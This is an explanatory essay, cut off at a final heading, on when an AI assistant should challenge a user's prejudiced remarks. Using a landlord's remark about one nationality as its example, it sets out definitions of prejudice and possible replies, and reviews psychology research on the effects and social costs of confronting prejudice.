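# When an AI assistant should challenge a user's prejudiced statements

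## What counts as prejudice and what counts as a challenge

People who use AI assistants sometimes express prejudice, either as the point of the conversation or in passing. For example, a landlord might ask for help with a letter to a tenant whose rent is two weeks late, and add that people of the tenant's nationality never pay their rent. The assistant can write this routine letter without addressing the landlord's claim about a whole nation. Psychologists have run experiments on what happens when one person objects to another's prejudiced remark. Whether an AI assistant should object is a newer question, partly about evidence and partly about ethics, and any answer depends on what counts as prejudice and what counts as a challenge.

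### Prejudice, stereotype and discrimination

Prejudice is a negative attitude or belief about people because of the group they belong to. A stereotype is a generalised belief about what members of a group are like. Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Prejudice and Discrimination* defines discrimination as action, mostly negative, toward a person because of their membership in a group. The landlord's belief that people from that country do not pay is a stereotype and, because it is negative, also a prejudice. Disliking them without holding any particular belief about them is also a prejudice. Asking only tenants of that nationality for a double deposit is discrimination. The teaching module *Prejudice, Discrimination, and Stereotyping* points out that any of these can occur without the others; for example, people can react with hostility to a group they know no stereotypes about. Researchers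 use "intergroup bias" as the general term for all three.

Psychologists often also divide prejudice into feelings and beliefs. *Does Confronting Prejudice Reduce Intergroup Bias?* (Wood, Persson and colleagues, 2025), a pooled analysis of experiments, treats ratings of how warmly a person feels towards a group as affective prejudice, and agreement with general beliefs about the group as cognitive prejudice. The division matters for later results because a challenge may change what people say without changing their beliefs or feelings.

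Some AI models struggle to spot these components in a polite message. *SDARE-Bench* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,138 messages of the kind a single user might send to an assistant. Some messages stigmatised a group and some did not, and all had passed five automatic detectors of harmful content. On average, the models correctly judged whether stigma was present in 69% of cases. They labelled the stereotype correctly in 53%, discrimination in 52% and prejudice, which here meant an emotion such as fear, contempt or pity, in 48%. These percentages are a poor guide to the leading assistants, because all eight models were freely downloadable, several were small, and other language models had written the messages. But the landlord's remark is the same kind of message, since it contains no slur or abuse.

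### Remarks that resemble prejudice

A true statistic about a group is not a prejudice. Suppose a housing survey found that 9% of tenants from the country in question had paid late in the past year, against 6% of all tenants. A landlord who quotes the survey makes a claim that anyone can check. "They never pay" is a claim about the group as a whole. The psychologists Bian and Cimpian call beliefs of this kind generic, and distinguish them from statistical beliefs, which concern a number or proportion. People accept the sentence "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes do, so their acceptance of a generic sentence depends only loosely on how many members of the group it fits. Yet in experiments, most people who met an unfamiliar generic claim assumed that it held for more than 90% of the category. A landlord could start from a real gap of three percentage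 points, sum it up as "they don't pay", and leave the next landlord believing that nearly all of them default.

Not everyone accepts that this makes stereotypes inaccurate. Jussim's *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, a reply to Bian and Cimpian, cites more than 50 studies that compared people's beliefs about groups with measured facts. Nearly all the correlations for widely shared stereotypes were above 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match. Jussim also objects that his critics have not measured how many stereotypes are generic, or what people mean by them. Someone who agrees that Alaska is cold, for example, need not think it is cold there every day. The dispute is unresolved, but the landlord's sentence, taken literally, is inaccurate on either view. Jussim holds that nearly all claims that "all of them are X" are inaccurate, because people vary too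 much, and he lists national character among the subjects on which stereotypes are often wrong. But his Alaska example suggests some caution about taking the sentence literally. The landlord may be using "never" loosely to mean "often late", and the assistant cannot know that without asking.

Even an accurate figure about a group can mislead about an individual. In *Replies to Contributors*, Puddifoot (2025) argues that a judgement that matches the base rate (how common a trait is in a group) can still be an error, and that a stereotype may be irrelevant to the case at hand. For example, a landlord who has a tenant's payment record learns little more from a national average.

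Philosophers also disagree about whether a stereotype has to be false. Puddifoot places Lawrence Blum among those who define stereotypes as false, and Erin Beeghly, Miranda Fricker and Jussim among those who do not. In *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?* (2021), Beeghly argues against what she calls the falsity hypothesis. The definition above follows Beeghly in allowing a stereotype to be true, false or somewhere in between, so identifying a statement as a stereotype does not refute it.

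Some statements only report a bad experience. "My last two tenants from there left owing three months' rent" describes what two people did, and the landlord who writes it may just be angry about the money. Even if the landlord goes on to generalise, that may not be prejudice. Vinten (2025), in *On Prejudice*, defends the traditional view, which goes back to the psychologist Gordon Allport, that a mistaken prejudgement becomes a prejudice only if it survives new knowledge that should overturn it. The stock example is Solomon, a boy in an isolated farming community who believes that women are poor at abstract thought because everyone around him says so. On Fricker's account, he is only mistaken at first, and becomes prejudiced when he studies beside capable women at university and still believes it.

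Endre Begby rejects this. He defines a prejudice by its content, as a negatively charged stereotype, and argues that Solomon can hold one without any fault in his reasoning. If Solomon's belief is generic, a few brilliant women don't refute it, just as a few uninfected mosquitoes don't refute the claim that mosquitoes carry the virus. Begby grants that enough brilliant women eventually would. In Cardiff University's *Prejudiced Belief* (2021), he adds that blame and harm are separate questions. People raised on misinformation may not be to blame for their beliefs, but those they treat unfairly are still entitled to redress.

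Allport's test is hard for an assistant to apply because a single message cannot show whether the landlord would give up the belief after seeing the survey. Begby's approach requires only the words of the remark, as does the definition used here, which classifies the remark without judging how far the speaker is at fault.

The wording of a political position may not show whether it is prejudiced. People say "The council should house citizens first" out of hostility to foreigners, because of a theory about what states owe their members, or for both reasons. Research measures do not always separate politics from prejudice either. Wood and colleagues count scores on the modern sexism scale as cognitive prejudice, but the scale includes a question about whether discrimination against women is still a problem in the United States, on which people also divide politically. People also disagree about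 definitions. Some American anti-racism educators reserve "racism" for prejudice backed by institutional power, so that a member of a minority can be prejudiced but not racist. Agreeing on definitions would not end such disputes. Puddifoot (2026), in *Book Review*, a discussion of Beeghly's latest book, imagines an argument over whether one politician has wrongly stereotyped another. Some defenders deny that the remark was disrespectful, while others admit it but say that the benefits outweighed the disrespect. Testimony from people who have suffered such treatment is unlikely to persuade either group.

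Someone who tells a joke or quotes a statement may not mean it. A joke about tenants from that country slipping out at night asserts nothing, yet it works only if the listener knows the stereotype. Where people draw the line seems to depend on the group. Wood and colleagues cite earlier findings that people take less offence at sexist statements and jokes than at racist ones. Quotation is the clearest case. If the tenant writes to the assistant, "my landlord says people from my country never pay, help me answer", the user is repeating a prejudiced statement aimed at them. Philosophers call this the difference between using a phrase and mentioning it, and automated systems have confused the two. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) cites a known type of false alarm in which software flags a comment as toxic when the writer is reporting that they deleted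 a toxic comment.

### From agreement to refusal

Psychologists call a challenge a confrontation. Wood and colleagues use the definition from Shelton and colleagues (2006), which is expressing "dissatisfaction with prejudicial and discriminatory treatment" directly to whoever is responsible for it. Complaining to a friend afterwards does not count, and neither does hinting at an objection. Wood and colleagues excluded an experimental condition in which a partner only wondered whether some people might find fault with the participant's answers, but they included automated feedback telling participants that they had shown bias on a computer task.

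An assistant can do more than object or keep quiet. The table lists seven options, roughly from the weakest opposition to the strongest, each with a line the assistant might write to the landlord. The survey figures are the invented ones from above.

| Reply | On the tenancy letter |
|---|---|
| Agree | "Yes, tenants from there are a risk, so I've made the letter firm." |
| Carry on in silence | "Here is your letter." |
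| Supply accurate information without comment | "Here is your letter. Last year 91% of tenants from that country paid on time, against 94% of all tenants." |
| Ask a question | "Has this tenant paid late before, or are you going by nationality?" |
| Disagree with reasons | "I don't think that's right: 91% of them paid on time last year. Here is a letter based on this tenant's record." |
| Reproach | "That is a prejudiced thing to say about a whole nation." |
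| Refuse | "I won't help with this letter." |

Agreeing is the only reply here that adds to the prejudice. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021), an early catalogue of unsafe chatbot behaviour, includes it as "toxicity agreement" because a chatbot that endorses a harmful remark helps to spread it. An assistant that does not respond to the remark does not endorse it, provided that the letter leaves nationality out.

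The replies in the table begin to meet the research definition somewhere around the middle. Giving only information contradicts the landlord without expressing dissatisfaction. A question may be a request for facts or an indirect objection, and the landlord may not be able to tell which. Disagreeing and giving reasons is a challenge, and it is also a factual correction when the reasons are evidence against the claim. In a reproach, the assistant says that the remark, or the person who made it, is morally at fault. This can be true and still give the landlord no reason to think differently about tenants. Refusal differs in kind from the other replies because the assistant withholds the help the landlord came for, and without an explanation the landlord may not even learn what the objection was. Refusal makes more sense when the task itself is discriminatory, such as writing a letter that demands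 the double deposit from only one nationality. The more openly the assistant tries to change the landlord's mind, the more likely it is to be accused of paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices or thinking, without consent, for that person's own good.

The order is approximate because tone can outweigh form, so a sarcastic question can sting more than a friendly correction. *Echoes of Norms* (2026), a study of automated counterspeech (replies that argue against hateful speech instead of removing it), classifies replies by strategy, by whether their tone is positive or negative, and by whether they are questions. The challenges that psychologists have tested on people also often mix styles. In one experiment that Wood and colleagues describe, the challenger corrected the participant by suggesting that a Black man wandering the streets might be a lost tourist, reproached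 them by calling their answer "kind of racist", and ended with a question, "don't you think?". When two of the reviewers independently sorted such wordings by style, their agreement was only 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This makes findings about which style works best less certain.

### How to read the numbers

Most of the evidence on whether challenges work comes from randomised comparisons. Researchers randomly assign people either to receive a challenge or to a control group that receives none, then measure bias in both groups. Random assignment matters because people who are challenged in ordinary life may already be more prejudiced than those who are not. It makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference larger than chance would produce is due to the challenge.

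Studies measure bias in different units, so researchers convert the difference between the groups' averages into standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread. The result is called an effect size, written d or g (g corrects for small samples). If a 100-point scale of coldness towards a group has a standard deviation of 20, an effect size of 0.5 means that people who were challenged average 10 points less cold than the control group, and 0.1 means 2 points. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

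These effect sizes are easier to understand as the probability that a randomly chosen person who was challenged shows less bias than a randomly chosen person who was not. With no effect, the probability is 50%. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the probability for an effect size d is Φ(d/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. That is about 53% for an effect size of 0.1, 56% for 0.2, 64% for 0.5 and 71% for 0.8. So even with a medium effect (0.5), the unchallenged person shows less bias in more than a third of pairs. These percentages compare two groups and don't measure how many people became less biased after being challenged.

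These estimates come with two kinds of interval. A 95% confidence interval shows how precisely the studies have estimated the average effect. The method used to calculate it produces intervals that contain the true average 95% of the time. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no average effect, but they do not prove that there is none. A prediction interval shows where the true effect would probably fall in a new study similar to those already done. It is wider because effects vary with the setting, the people and the wording of the challenge.

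The prediction interval for Wood and colleagues' overall estimate is much wider than the confidence interval. The average is 0.54, with a confidence interval from 0.40 to 0.67, or about 61% to 68% in the odds used above. The prediction interval runs from −0.27 to 1.34, or 42% to 83%. On average, the challenged participants clearly showed less bias, but a new experiment of the same general type could plausibly find a very large benefit, no benefit, or a modest increase in bias.

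## Does being challenged change what people say and think?

Most of the experiments behind that average use a version of a guessing task that the psychologists Czopp, Monteith and Mark published in 2006. Participants look at photographs of people, each with a short description, and say what they infer about them. In a few cases, the person is Black and the description can be read two ways. For example, someone who "can be found behind bars" could be a criminal or a bartender.

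After this first round, the researchers challenge some of the participants. In one of the 2006 experiments, a typed message told participants that they had said "some stereotypical things like criminal, bum, and welfare" about the pictures of Black people. The researchers pose as fellow participants when they object, Czopp explains in Western Washington University's *Lessons in the Delicate Art of Confronting Offensive Speech*. The challenged participants and the control group then complete a second round, and the researchers count the stereotyped answers.

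Czopp, Monteith and Mark ran three experiments, varying the hostility of the challenge in the first and the race of the challenger in the second. In both, challenged participants later gave fewer stereotyped answers than the control group, however hostile the challenge and whatever the challenger's race. They disliked the challenger, especially a hostile one, but also felt bad about themselves. In the third experiment, challenged participants later reported less prejudiced attitudes.

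A drop in stereotyped answers is hard to interpret. The task is a kind of riddle, and someone can answer "criminal" because the association comes quickly to mind, without believing that Black men are usually criminals. A person who switches to "bartender" in the second round has therefore not necessarily given up a belief. Participants have also just learned which answers a fellow participant objects to, and may only want to avoid another complaint. The attitude measure in the third experiment is a more direct test of whether people changed their minds, but the later research gives its result little support.

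### What the pooled results show

Wood and colleagues gathered 91 effect sizes from 32 studies dated between 1999 and 2023. The average effect size, 0.54, combines very different outcomes. Grouping the results by what the researchers measured after the challenge explains roughly a third of the variation beyond chance. The last column of the table gives the odds that a challenged person shows less bias than an unchallenged one.

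| Outcome | Effect sizes | Average | Confidence interval | Prediction interval | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using or endorsing stereotypes | 45 | 0.71 | 0.58 to 0.84 | 0.09 to 1.33 | 69% |
| Behaviour | 10 | 0.50 | 0.07 to 0.93 | −0.24 to 1.25 | 64% |
| Intending to control one's bias | 10 | 0.41 | 0.19 to 0.63 | −0.23 to 1.05 | 61% |
| Prejudiced beliefs | 22 | 0.06 | −0.12 to 0.24 | −0.57 to 0.69 | 52% |

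Stereotype use is the only outcome whose prediction interval lies entirely above zero, so a new experiment measuring it would probably find some benefit. For prejudiced beliefs, the average effect is close to zero, and the confidence interval includes at most a small benefit. Whether a challenge makes people feel warmer towards a group is unknown, because only two effect sizes are available for such feelings. The estimate for behaviour comes from only two studies.

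The contrast between stereotype use and beliefs may be partly due to how researchers designed the studies. More than 40% of the effect sizes come from experiments that challenged people for giving stereotyped answers and then measured whether they gave fewer. Wood and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether stereotype use is unusually easy to change, or whether a challenge mainly changes the specific thing it is about. Someone who hears that "criminal" was a stereotyped answer can apply that to the next photograph, but has heard no argument about, for example, whether discrimination is still a problem, which is the sort of question found on belief scales.

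The participants were also a narrow group. The median sample had an average age of 19 and was 97% white, and every sample but one came from the United States. Students may be more tolerant than other people, although Wood and colleagues point out that many of the universities were in states that score above the median on at least one measure of racial prejudice. They add that students may not resemble their states' populations. In a 2020 dissertation, *Expecting Prejudice Confrontation to Backfire*, Kroeper raises the separate concern that the earlier experiments had all tested challenges in settings where most people disapprove of prejudice. A challenger in such a setting has the support of the other people present, and the same challenge might achieve less among friends who all enjoy a prejudiced joke.

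Small experiments tended to find larger effects than big ones. This can happen when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished, which makes the average too high. Wood and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the pattern, because some large, highly significant results also seem to be missing, and small studies may differ from large ones in quality. Still, unpublished results averaged 0.43, against 0.62 for published ones. Results from studies with a high risk of bias, meaning flaws in method that could distort the findings, averaged 0.64, while results from studies that raised only "some concern" averaged 0.40. Neither difference was statistically significant, but no study was rated low-risk, so a cautious reader might put the overall effect nearer 0.4 than 0.54.

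Paluck, Porat, Clark and Green (2021) pooled experiments on many other ways of reducing prejudice, including contact between groups, diversity training and entertainment, and found small to medium effects. Wood and colleagues judge the average effect of a challenge to be similar or slightly larger. However, they conclude that many other methods are better at changing what people believe, although often only slightly. A challenge has the practical advantage that anyone can make one on the spot, without organising a programme.

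### A field experiment on Twitter

All the field results in the review come from one experiment, reported in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (Munger, 2016). Munger searched Twitter in August and September 2015 for users who had directed an extreme anti-Black slur at someone else. He kept only those whose recent tweets were regularly offensive, and left out minors and people who seemed to be joking with friends. He aimed to include only white men, but 158 of the 242 users in the final sample showed neither a real name nor a picture of themselves.

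Munger assigned 51 of these users to a control group and the rest to one of four types of account that he ran. Each account had a cartoon portrait and an invented name that suggested either a white or a Black man. Some had at most ten followers, while others had between 500 and 550, most of them bought. Within a day of the slur, one of the accounts replied, telling the user to remember that real people are hurt when he harasses them with that kind of language. The accounts posed as people, and only three users accused them of being bots, so the results concern challenges that seemed to come from a human.

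Only the white accounts with many followers produced a statistically significant reduction. In the first week, users challenged by one of these accounts cut their use of the slur by 0.26 a day more than the control group, or about one fewer every four days. The difference shrank to 0.16 a day over two weeks and 0.11 over a month, and after two months Munger could no longer detect it. He estimates that the 50 users in this group sent 186 fewer tweets containing the slur in the month after the challenge. The other three types of account seemed to reduce use of the slur by less. With about 50 users in each group, chance could explain those smaller reductions.

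Some users reacted with backlash, a hostile response that can mean either disliking the challenger or becoming more biased. About 30% replied to the account that challenged them, and a few insulted it with more slurs. Among the 84 users who showed a name or a picture, no type of account reduced slur use, and those challenged by a Black account with few followers used the slur 0.28 more times a day than the control group. Munger had predicted that identifiable users would respond better than anonymous ones. But each of the five groups had only about 17 identifiable users, so the increase is weak evidence that such challenges generally backfire.

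Munger's results are more realistic than those of the laboratory studies, since his users had chosen to harass someone and did not know that anyone was counting their slurs. They are also less certain. Some accounts disappeared or became private during the study, and he treated their later slur use as zero. Assuming instead that they carried on as before made the estimates only slightly smaller. Wood and colleagues put the average of all his results at 0.31, with a confidence interval from −0.44 to 1.07. That range includes both a large benefit and a moderate increase in slurs.

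### How long the effect lasts and how far it spreads

Only six of the studies in the review waited before measuring bias. In 2018, the psychologists Chaney and Sanchez published two of the first experiments to do so. According to Rutgers University's *Don't let racist comments pass this holiday season, Rutgers psychologists say*, they recruited two groups of about 100 white students. Students who were challenged used fewer negative stereotypes a week later, with an effect size of about 1.0. In the second experiment, they also held back when they encountered stereotypical cues on a different task.

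In *The Breadth of Confrontations as a Prejudice Reduction Strategy*, Chaney, Sanchez and colleagues examined whether a challenge about one group affects how people treat others. In their first experiment, white students completed the photograph task aloud. The experimenter told some of them that their answers about Black men seemed "a little offensive" and that people shouldn't use stereotypes. A week later, 193 students did a similar task online. Challenged students gave stereotyped answers to 24% of the key items about Latino men, against 37% in the control group (effect size 0.38), and to 21% of those about Black men, against 33% (effect size 0.51).

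The control group in this experiment also improved, although nobody had challenged its members. At the start they gave stereotyped answers to 75% of the key items about Black men. A week later they did so on only 31% of the items that appeared both times. Part of this fall is probably a statistical artefact, because Chaney and colleagues had excluded students who gave no stereotyped answers in the first round, and people selected for high scores tend to score lower the next time. A change in the format may also have contributed. Without a control group, all of this improvement would have looked like an effect of the challenge.

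In a second experiment, with a shorter delay of 15 to 20 minutes, students who had heard a challenge about Black stereotypes also made fewer assumptions based on gender roles, such as that a woman who works in a hospital is a nurse. They made such assumptions on 56% of key items, compared with 69% in the control group. They also used fewer positive stereotypes of Black people. Their use of positive stereotypes of Asian people did not change, and both groups gave stereotyped answers to more than 90% of those items.

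These students may have been avoiding only the kind of answer that had drawn a complaint. Chaney and colleagues tried to rule this out in a third experiment by making the challenge and the later measurement look unrelated. White men recruited online discussed moral dilemmas in writing with a supposed partner, whose replies were scripted. One dilemma involved a nurse, and the partner told some of the men that they had called the nurse "she" and should not use stereotypes. One to three days later, in what looked like a separate survey, the challenged men gave stereotyped answers to 53% of the key items about Black men, compared with 71% in the control group. For the items about Latino men, the figures were 33% and 47%.

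Chaney and colleagues consider this the strongest demonstration so far that a challenge has broad effects, but it has a serious weakness. Only 11 of the 36 challenged men in the final analysis had written "she" or "her". The researchers argue that the others probably believed they had, since 88% of a separate group of 34 men remembered calling the nurse a woman when only 15% had done so. However, they removed 30 men who thought the conversation was fake. Of these, 24 came from the challenged group, and 20 had noticed that the accusation was false. This undoes much of the benefit of random assignment, because far more sceptics were removed from the challenged group than from the control group. Men who readily accept that they have stereotyped a nurse may use fewer racial stereotypes even without being challenged.

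People who are challenged might also begin to challenge others. *From confronted to confronter?* (Chaney, O'Dea and Pereira-Jorge, 2025) tested this with white participants who had used negative stereotypes of Black people. A week after being challenged, participants used fewer stereotypes than the control group, as in earlier work. They were also more likely to say they would object to prejudice in an imagined situation, and a month later they were more likely to report dwelling on their own biases. But they did not report challenging anyone more often in real life.

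### Why a challenge might work

In Monteith's account, people begin to control their own prejudice when they notice that they have acted differently from how they think they should. That standard may be their own or what they think other people expect. They feel guilty or ashamed and go over the incident afterwards (rumination). Over time, the circumstances of the incident become a warning sign, and when something similar comes up, they slow down and check their first response.

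Monteith, Mallett and Hildebrand built this account into a wider model in 2022, called Validity and Impugnment as Determinants of Other-Confrontation Consequences (VIDOCC). Perceived validity is whether the challenged person accepts that their remark or act was biased. If they don't, they notice no discrepancy, and the model predicts no reduction in bias. Impugnment is the person's sense that the challenge attacks their character, and it relates to how they feel about the challenger. A landlord might admit to a friend that "they never pay" was unfair and still resent the friend for bringing it up. Monteith writes that people like challengers less, but that this does not interfere with the reduction in bias.

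Researchers have tested some parts of this model much more than others. Several experiments have found that a challenge increases guilt and similar feelings, and some have found that it increases rumination. The increase in negative feelings can be small. In the first of the spillover experiments, challenged students averaged 2.4 on a seven-point scale of negative feelings about themselves, compared with 2.0 in the control group, so both groups were near the bottom of the scale.

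It is less clear that guilt causes the later improvement. In the 2018 experiments, challenged people who reported more guilt and rumination also stereotyped less afterwards, and these responses statistically accounted for some of the effect. But across Chaney and colleagues' three later experiments, guilt and related feelings alone explained only one of eight effects. In the nurse experiment, a stronger wish to treat races equally helped explain the fall in stereotypes about Black men, but not the similar fall for Latino men. Even the positive results could have another explanation, because researchers can randomly assign the challenge but not the guilt. People who already care about equality may both feel guiltier and try harder to avoid stereotyping.

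Perceived validity is central to VIDOCC, yet Wood and colleagues found no study that had directly tested whether a challenge fails when the person rejects it. The nurse experiment could have provided some evidence, because the model predicts no effect on the men who knew that the accusation was false, but the researchers had removed those men. Wood and colleagues' own results allow only an indirect check. Monteith and her co-authors argue that people find challenges about racism more valid than challenges about sexism, which implies that challenges about racism should work better. The average effect was 0.69 for bias against Black people and 0.40 for bias against women, but the overall test for differences between target groups was not significant. Challenges about sexism have also often come with evidence or arguments that the bias was real, which may have narrowed the gap.

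There is also limited evidence that challenges work by making people aware of what others expect of them. Challenges that stress social disapproval have not reduced bias more than other challenges, and people who worry more about others' disapproval have not responded better. However, a 2007 dissertation by Mark found that challenges reduced sexism most among highly prejudiced people who also learned that others disapproved of sexism. This makes sense if such people have no personal standard that the remark violates.

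### Compliance or conviction

A person who stops making prejudiced remarks after a challenge may have changed their mind, or may only be complying to avoid more trouble. The pooled results are evidence against a general change of mind, because stereotype use fell while beliefs barely changed. The results of Munger's experiment also look more like compliance, because his short message contained no evidence about Black people, and its effect depended on who seemed to be sending it and wore off within two months.

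Compliance does not explain all of these results, however. In the delayed experiments, challenged participants used fewer stereotypes in an online task days later, with no challenger present. In the nurse experiment, none of the men said they suspected a link between the conversation and the later survey, so if the effect is real despite the exclusions, they were not just trying to satisfy the person who had complained.

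Monteith's account fits these results better than either compliance or conversion. Many people already believe that they should not judge others by race or sex, but do so when they answer quickly. A challenge may make them apply that belief more carefully. Their scores on a prejudice scale would hardly change, because they have not gained a new belief. This would explain why stereotype use and intentions change more than beliefs do. This kind of reminder would not help much with people who are openly and deliberately prejudiced, and for them compliance may be the most that a single challenge can achieve. Czopp, Monteith and Mark observe that such people lack a personal standard against prejudice but still know the stigma of being "publicly labeled a bigot."

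All the challenges in the review were single responses made soon after the remark. Repeated challenges might strengthen the warning signs that Monteith describes, or people might learn to ignore the challenges or hide their views from the challenger. The existing experiments cannot settle which of these happens, or what effect a challenge has when it comes days after the remark, as many real ones do.

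Czopp, Monteith and Mark argue that even "situational compliance" eases the burden on the targets of prejudice and strengthens the norm against it. Someone who receives fewer racist messages is better off even if the senders' private views stay the same. This argument is strongest when the target would otherwise have seen or heard the remark, as on Twitter. It is weaker for private remarks, where silence may hide a prejudice that still affects the speaker's decisions.

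Challenging a private remark is useful mainly if it changes how the speaker later treats people. A change in intentions is weak evidence of that, because, as Wood and colleagues note, research on other topics shows that it usually leads to a much smaller change in behaviour. Two studies in their review measured behaviour, using outcomes such as slurs on Twitter and participants' own reports of avoiding bias. If a landlord stops saying that tenants of one nationality never pay but still asks only them for a double deposit, the tenants are no better off. Neither study measured decisions of this kind.

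## How people judge whoever challenges them

A person can use fewer stereotypes after a challenge and still dislike whoever made it. Psychologists call this dislike, and the avoidance that may follow, the social cost of confronting. It discourages people from speaking up. It also makes it harder to tell whether a challenge has worked, because the person challenged may be too annoyed to give a fair answer.

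In an early experiment from 2001, the psychologists Kaiser and Miller asked participants to judge an African American man who had failed a test. When he blamed discrimination, they saw him as a complainer and rated him less favourably than when he blamed the quality of his answers, however likely it was that he had really faced discrimination. In a second experiment, blaming other outside causes generally did not lower his ratings, so participants were not just reacting to excuses. Eliezer and Major cite this work in *It's not your fault* as evidence that people think badly of those who claim discrimination even when it certainly happened.

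Hildebrand (2022), in *The Role of Trust in Reducing Confrontation-Related Social Costs*, measured how people react to being accused themselves, which did not happen to Kaiser and Miller's participants. In the first experiment, 322 American students wrote answers to moral dilemmas featuring a chief executive, a programmer and a surgeon, and exchanged them with a supposed partner. A pre-programmed message then told some of the students that they had called these people "he", that women can have such jobs too, and that people should not make assumptions about gender.

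Afterwards, the students rated the partner, the conversation and how much they wanted to avoid the partner in future. The effect size for these ratings combined was 1.38, meaning there was about an 84% chance that a challenged student thought less of the partner than an unchallenged one did. Challenged students were only mildly angry, averaging 2.7 on a seven-point scale of feelings such as irritation with the partner, compared with 1.3 in the control group. The estimate may be biased because Hildebrand excluded 28 students who suspected that the partner was not real, and 25 of them had been challenged.

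The students were bothered partly by how they thought they looked to their partner. They were more likely than the control group to think their partner saw them as biased (4.4 versus 2.9 on another seven-point scale). Some versions of the message added that the partner was sure the student was not sexist and had just made a mistake. Students who received this reassurance felt about as threatened as those who did not.

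### Targets and allies

People's reactions to a challenge depend partly on who objects. In 2003, Czopp and Monteith studied how people react to challenges about racial and gender bias, including challenges that participants only imagined. According to Wood and colleagues, people were more likely to think a challenger was overreacting if the challenger belonged to the target group than if they were an ally. Hildebrand also cites the study as evidence that challenges about sexism have worse consequences for the challenger than challenges about racism. This fits the finding that people take less offence at sexist remarks than at racist ones, since an objection to something that seems minor can look excessive.

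In *Confronting prejudice* (2013), Gulker, Mark and Monteith had participants complete a task that supposedly revealed hidden racism or sexism, and someone then challenged them about the result. Participants accepted a challenge about racism more readily from a white person than from a Black person. *Coping With Stigma in the Workplace*, a review, describes the same pattern in workplaces: people from stigmatised groups who object to bias are less likely to be believed and are less well liked than majority-group members who object to the same bias, even when the bias is blatant and everyone acknowledges it.

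The usual explanation is that targets of prejudice seem to be arguing in their own interest. If a landlord says that people of a tenant's nationality never pay, and the tenant calls this unfair, the landlord may assume the tenant is objecting in order to keep the flat. A neighbour of another nationality has less to gain and so seems more objective. Monteith and her co-authors describe targets as having a "vested interest in bias reduction", which can make their objections seem less valid.

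In two studies for a 2013 dissertation at the University of Washington, Drury found that men and white people took challenges from women and Black people less seriously than challenges from allies, and that the motives they attributed to the challengers might explain the difference. Drury then had challengers stress that reducing prejudice benefits institutions and other groups. The individual studies did not show the expected improvement, but when Drury pooled them, people took targets of prejudice who argued this way as seriously as allies. This suggests that the individual studies were too small to detect the effect.

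Targets of a prejudice often know more about it than anyone else, and having a stake in the outcome does not make their objections wrong. People seem to recognise this. Wood and colleagues describe a study by Wallace, Craig and Wegener (2024) in which participants rated women who challenged gender bias as more biased than men who did so, but also as more expert. Wallace and colleagues call such challengers "biased but expert". If seeming biased weakens a challenge and seeming expert strengthens it, the two effects could roughly cancel out.

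This would help explain why targets are often less well received than allies but not clearly less effective. Munger's Twitter experiment found a significant reduction in slurs only after challenges from some of the white accounts, but two sets of laboratory studies found that the challenger's identity made no difference to later stereotyping. In *The Challenge of Confronting Ageism* (Horhota, Chasteen and Schindwolf, 2020), younger and older participants read a story in which either an older person or a bystander objected to an ageist act. They rated the older person who objected more negatively than the bystander who did, but thought the older person's objection was more likely to prevent a repeat.

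Allies also face some criticism. The two experiments in *It's not your fault* concern bystanders who claim that someone else has suffered discrimination, and the paper's subtitle refers to the social costs of doing so. How harshly people judge a claim also depends on what they already believe. In *Status legitimizing beliefs predict positivity toward whites who claim anti-white bias*, Wilkins, Wellman and Kaiser (2013) studied white participants' reactions to a white person who claimed to have suffered racial bias. Participants who rejected the view that status differences between groups are fair thought less of this person than of someone who blamed another outside cause. Those who accepted that view were more positive toward the claimant. People may therefore see someone as a complainer partly because they don't share the complaint.

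### Disliking the challenger and still improving

Dislike of a challenger can last for days. Hildebrand summarises an experiment by Monteith, Hildebrand and Mallett in which a confederate (someone secretly working with the researchers) challenged some participants about racial bias. Participants rated the confederate again online five to seven days later, and the challenge's negative effect on the ratings had grown since the first rating. Hildebrand also cites this work as evidence that a challenge can reduce bias for up to a week, so both effects may last.

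These findings are less secure than published ones. In 2022, Hildebrand listed the work as in preparation. Monteith's October 2023 CV (*Vita*) lists a 2020 conference talk by the same three researchers, "Reduced bias and interpersonal costs: Two independent confrontation processes", but no journal article with that title.

*Confronting intergroup biases* (2022) sets out the VIDOCC model, in which people who accept a challenge as valid improve, while those who feel attacked dislike the challenger.

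Hildebrand's first experiment partly tests whether people's opinion of a challenger is independent of the challenge's effect on them. After rating their partner, the students searched 30 sentences for writing problems, including sexist language. Challenged students disliked their partner more than the control group did, but they found more instances of sexist language, an average of 9.0 compared with 5.6 (an effect size of 0.68).

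Across all the students, the correlation between disliking the partner and finding sexist language was only 0.13. Even that may overstate the link, because the challenge raised both, and one can calculate from the group averages that this alone would produce a correlation of about 0.17. Among students who received the same treatment, then, those who disliked their partner most did about as well on the task as those who disliked their partner least.

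An organisation that judged Hildebrand's message by students' ratings of the sender would have dropped it, although it made them better at spotting sexist language. A bad rating is not a sign of success either, since the ratings in this experiment barely predicted improvement. An AI company that relied on its users' ratings would have the same problem if people judge machine challengers as they judge human ones, which is a separate question.

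People's replies to a challenge may be just as poor a guide to whether it worked. In the 2006 experiments by Czopp, Monteith and Mark, about half of the replies contained a denial, such as a claim that race had played no part in the answers or that the participant was not racist. Challenged participants still gave fewer stereotyped answers on average. Those who made denials may have improved less than the others, but a denial does not show that a challenge has failed.

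This argument has limits. Students were asked to look for sexist language minutes after someone had complained about theirs, so the search task measured how attentive they were more than what they believed. Dislike could also matter more over time than in one session, because people in ordinary life can choose whom they talk to, and someone who avoids a challenger will not hear that person's next objection.

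People also react less negatively to a challenger they trust. Hildebrand, Monteith and Arriaga (2023) researched the role of trust in three studies with a total of 1,019 participants. In the second study, participants whose partner challenged them about racism reacted less negatively to the partner if the two had first completed a trust-building exercise. In the third, participants reacted less negatively when they believed the challenge came from a friend rather than a stranger. Challenges reduced later expressions of bias in all three studies, so a challenger can be effective without being disliked.

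### Expected and actual reactions

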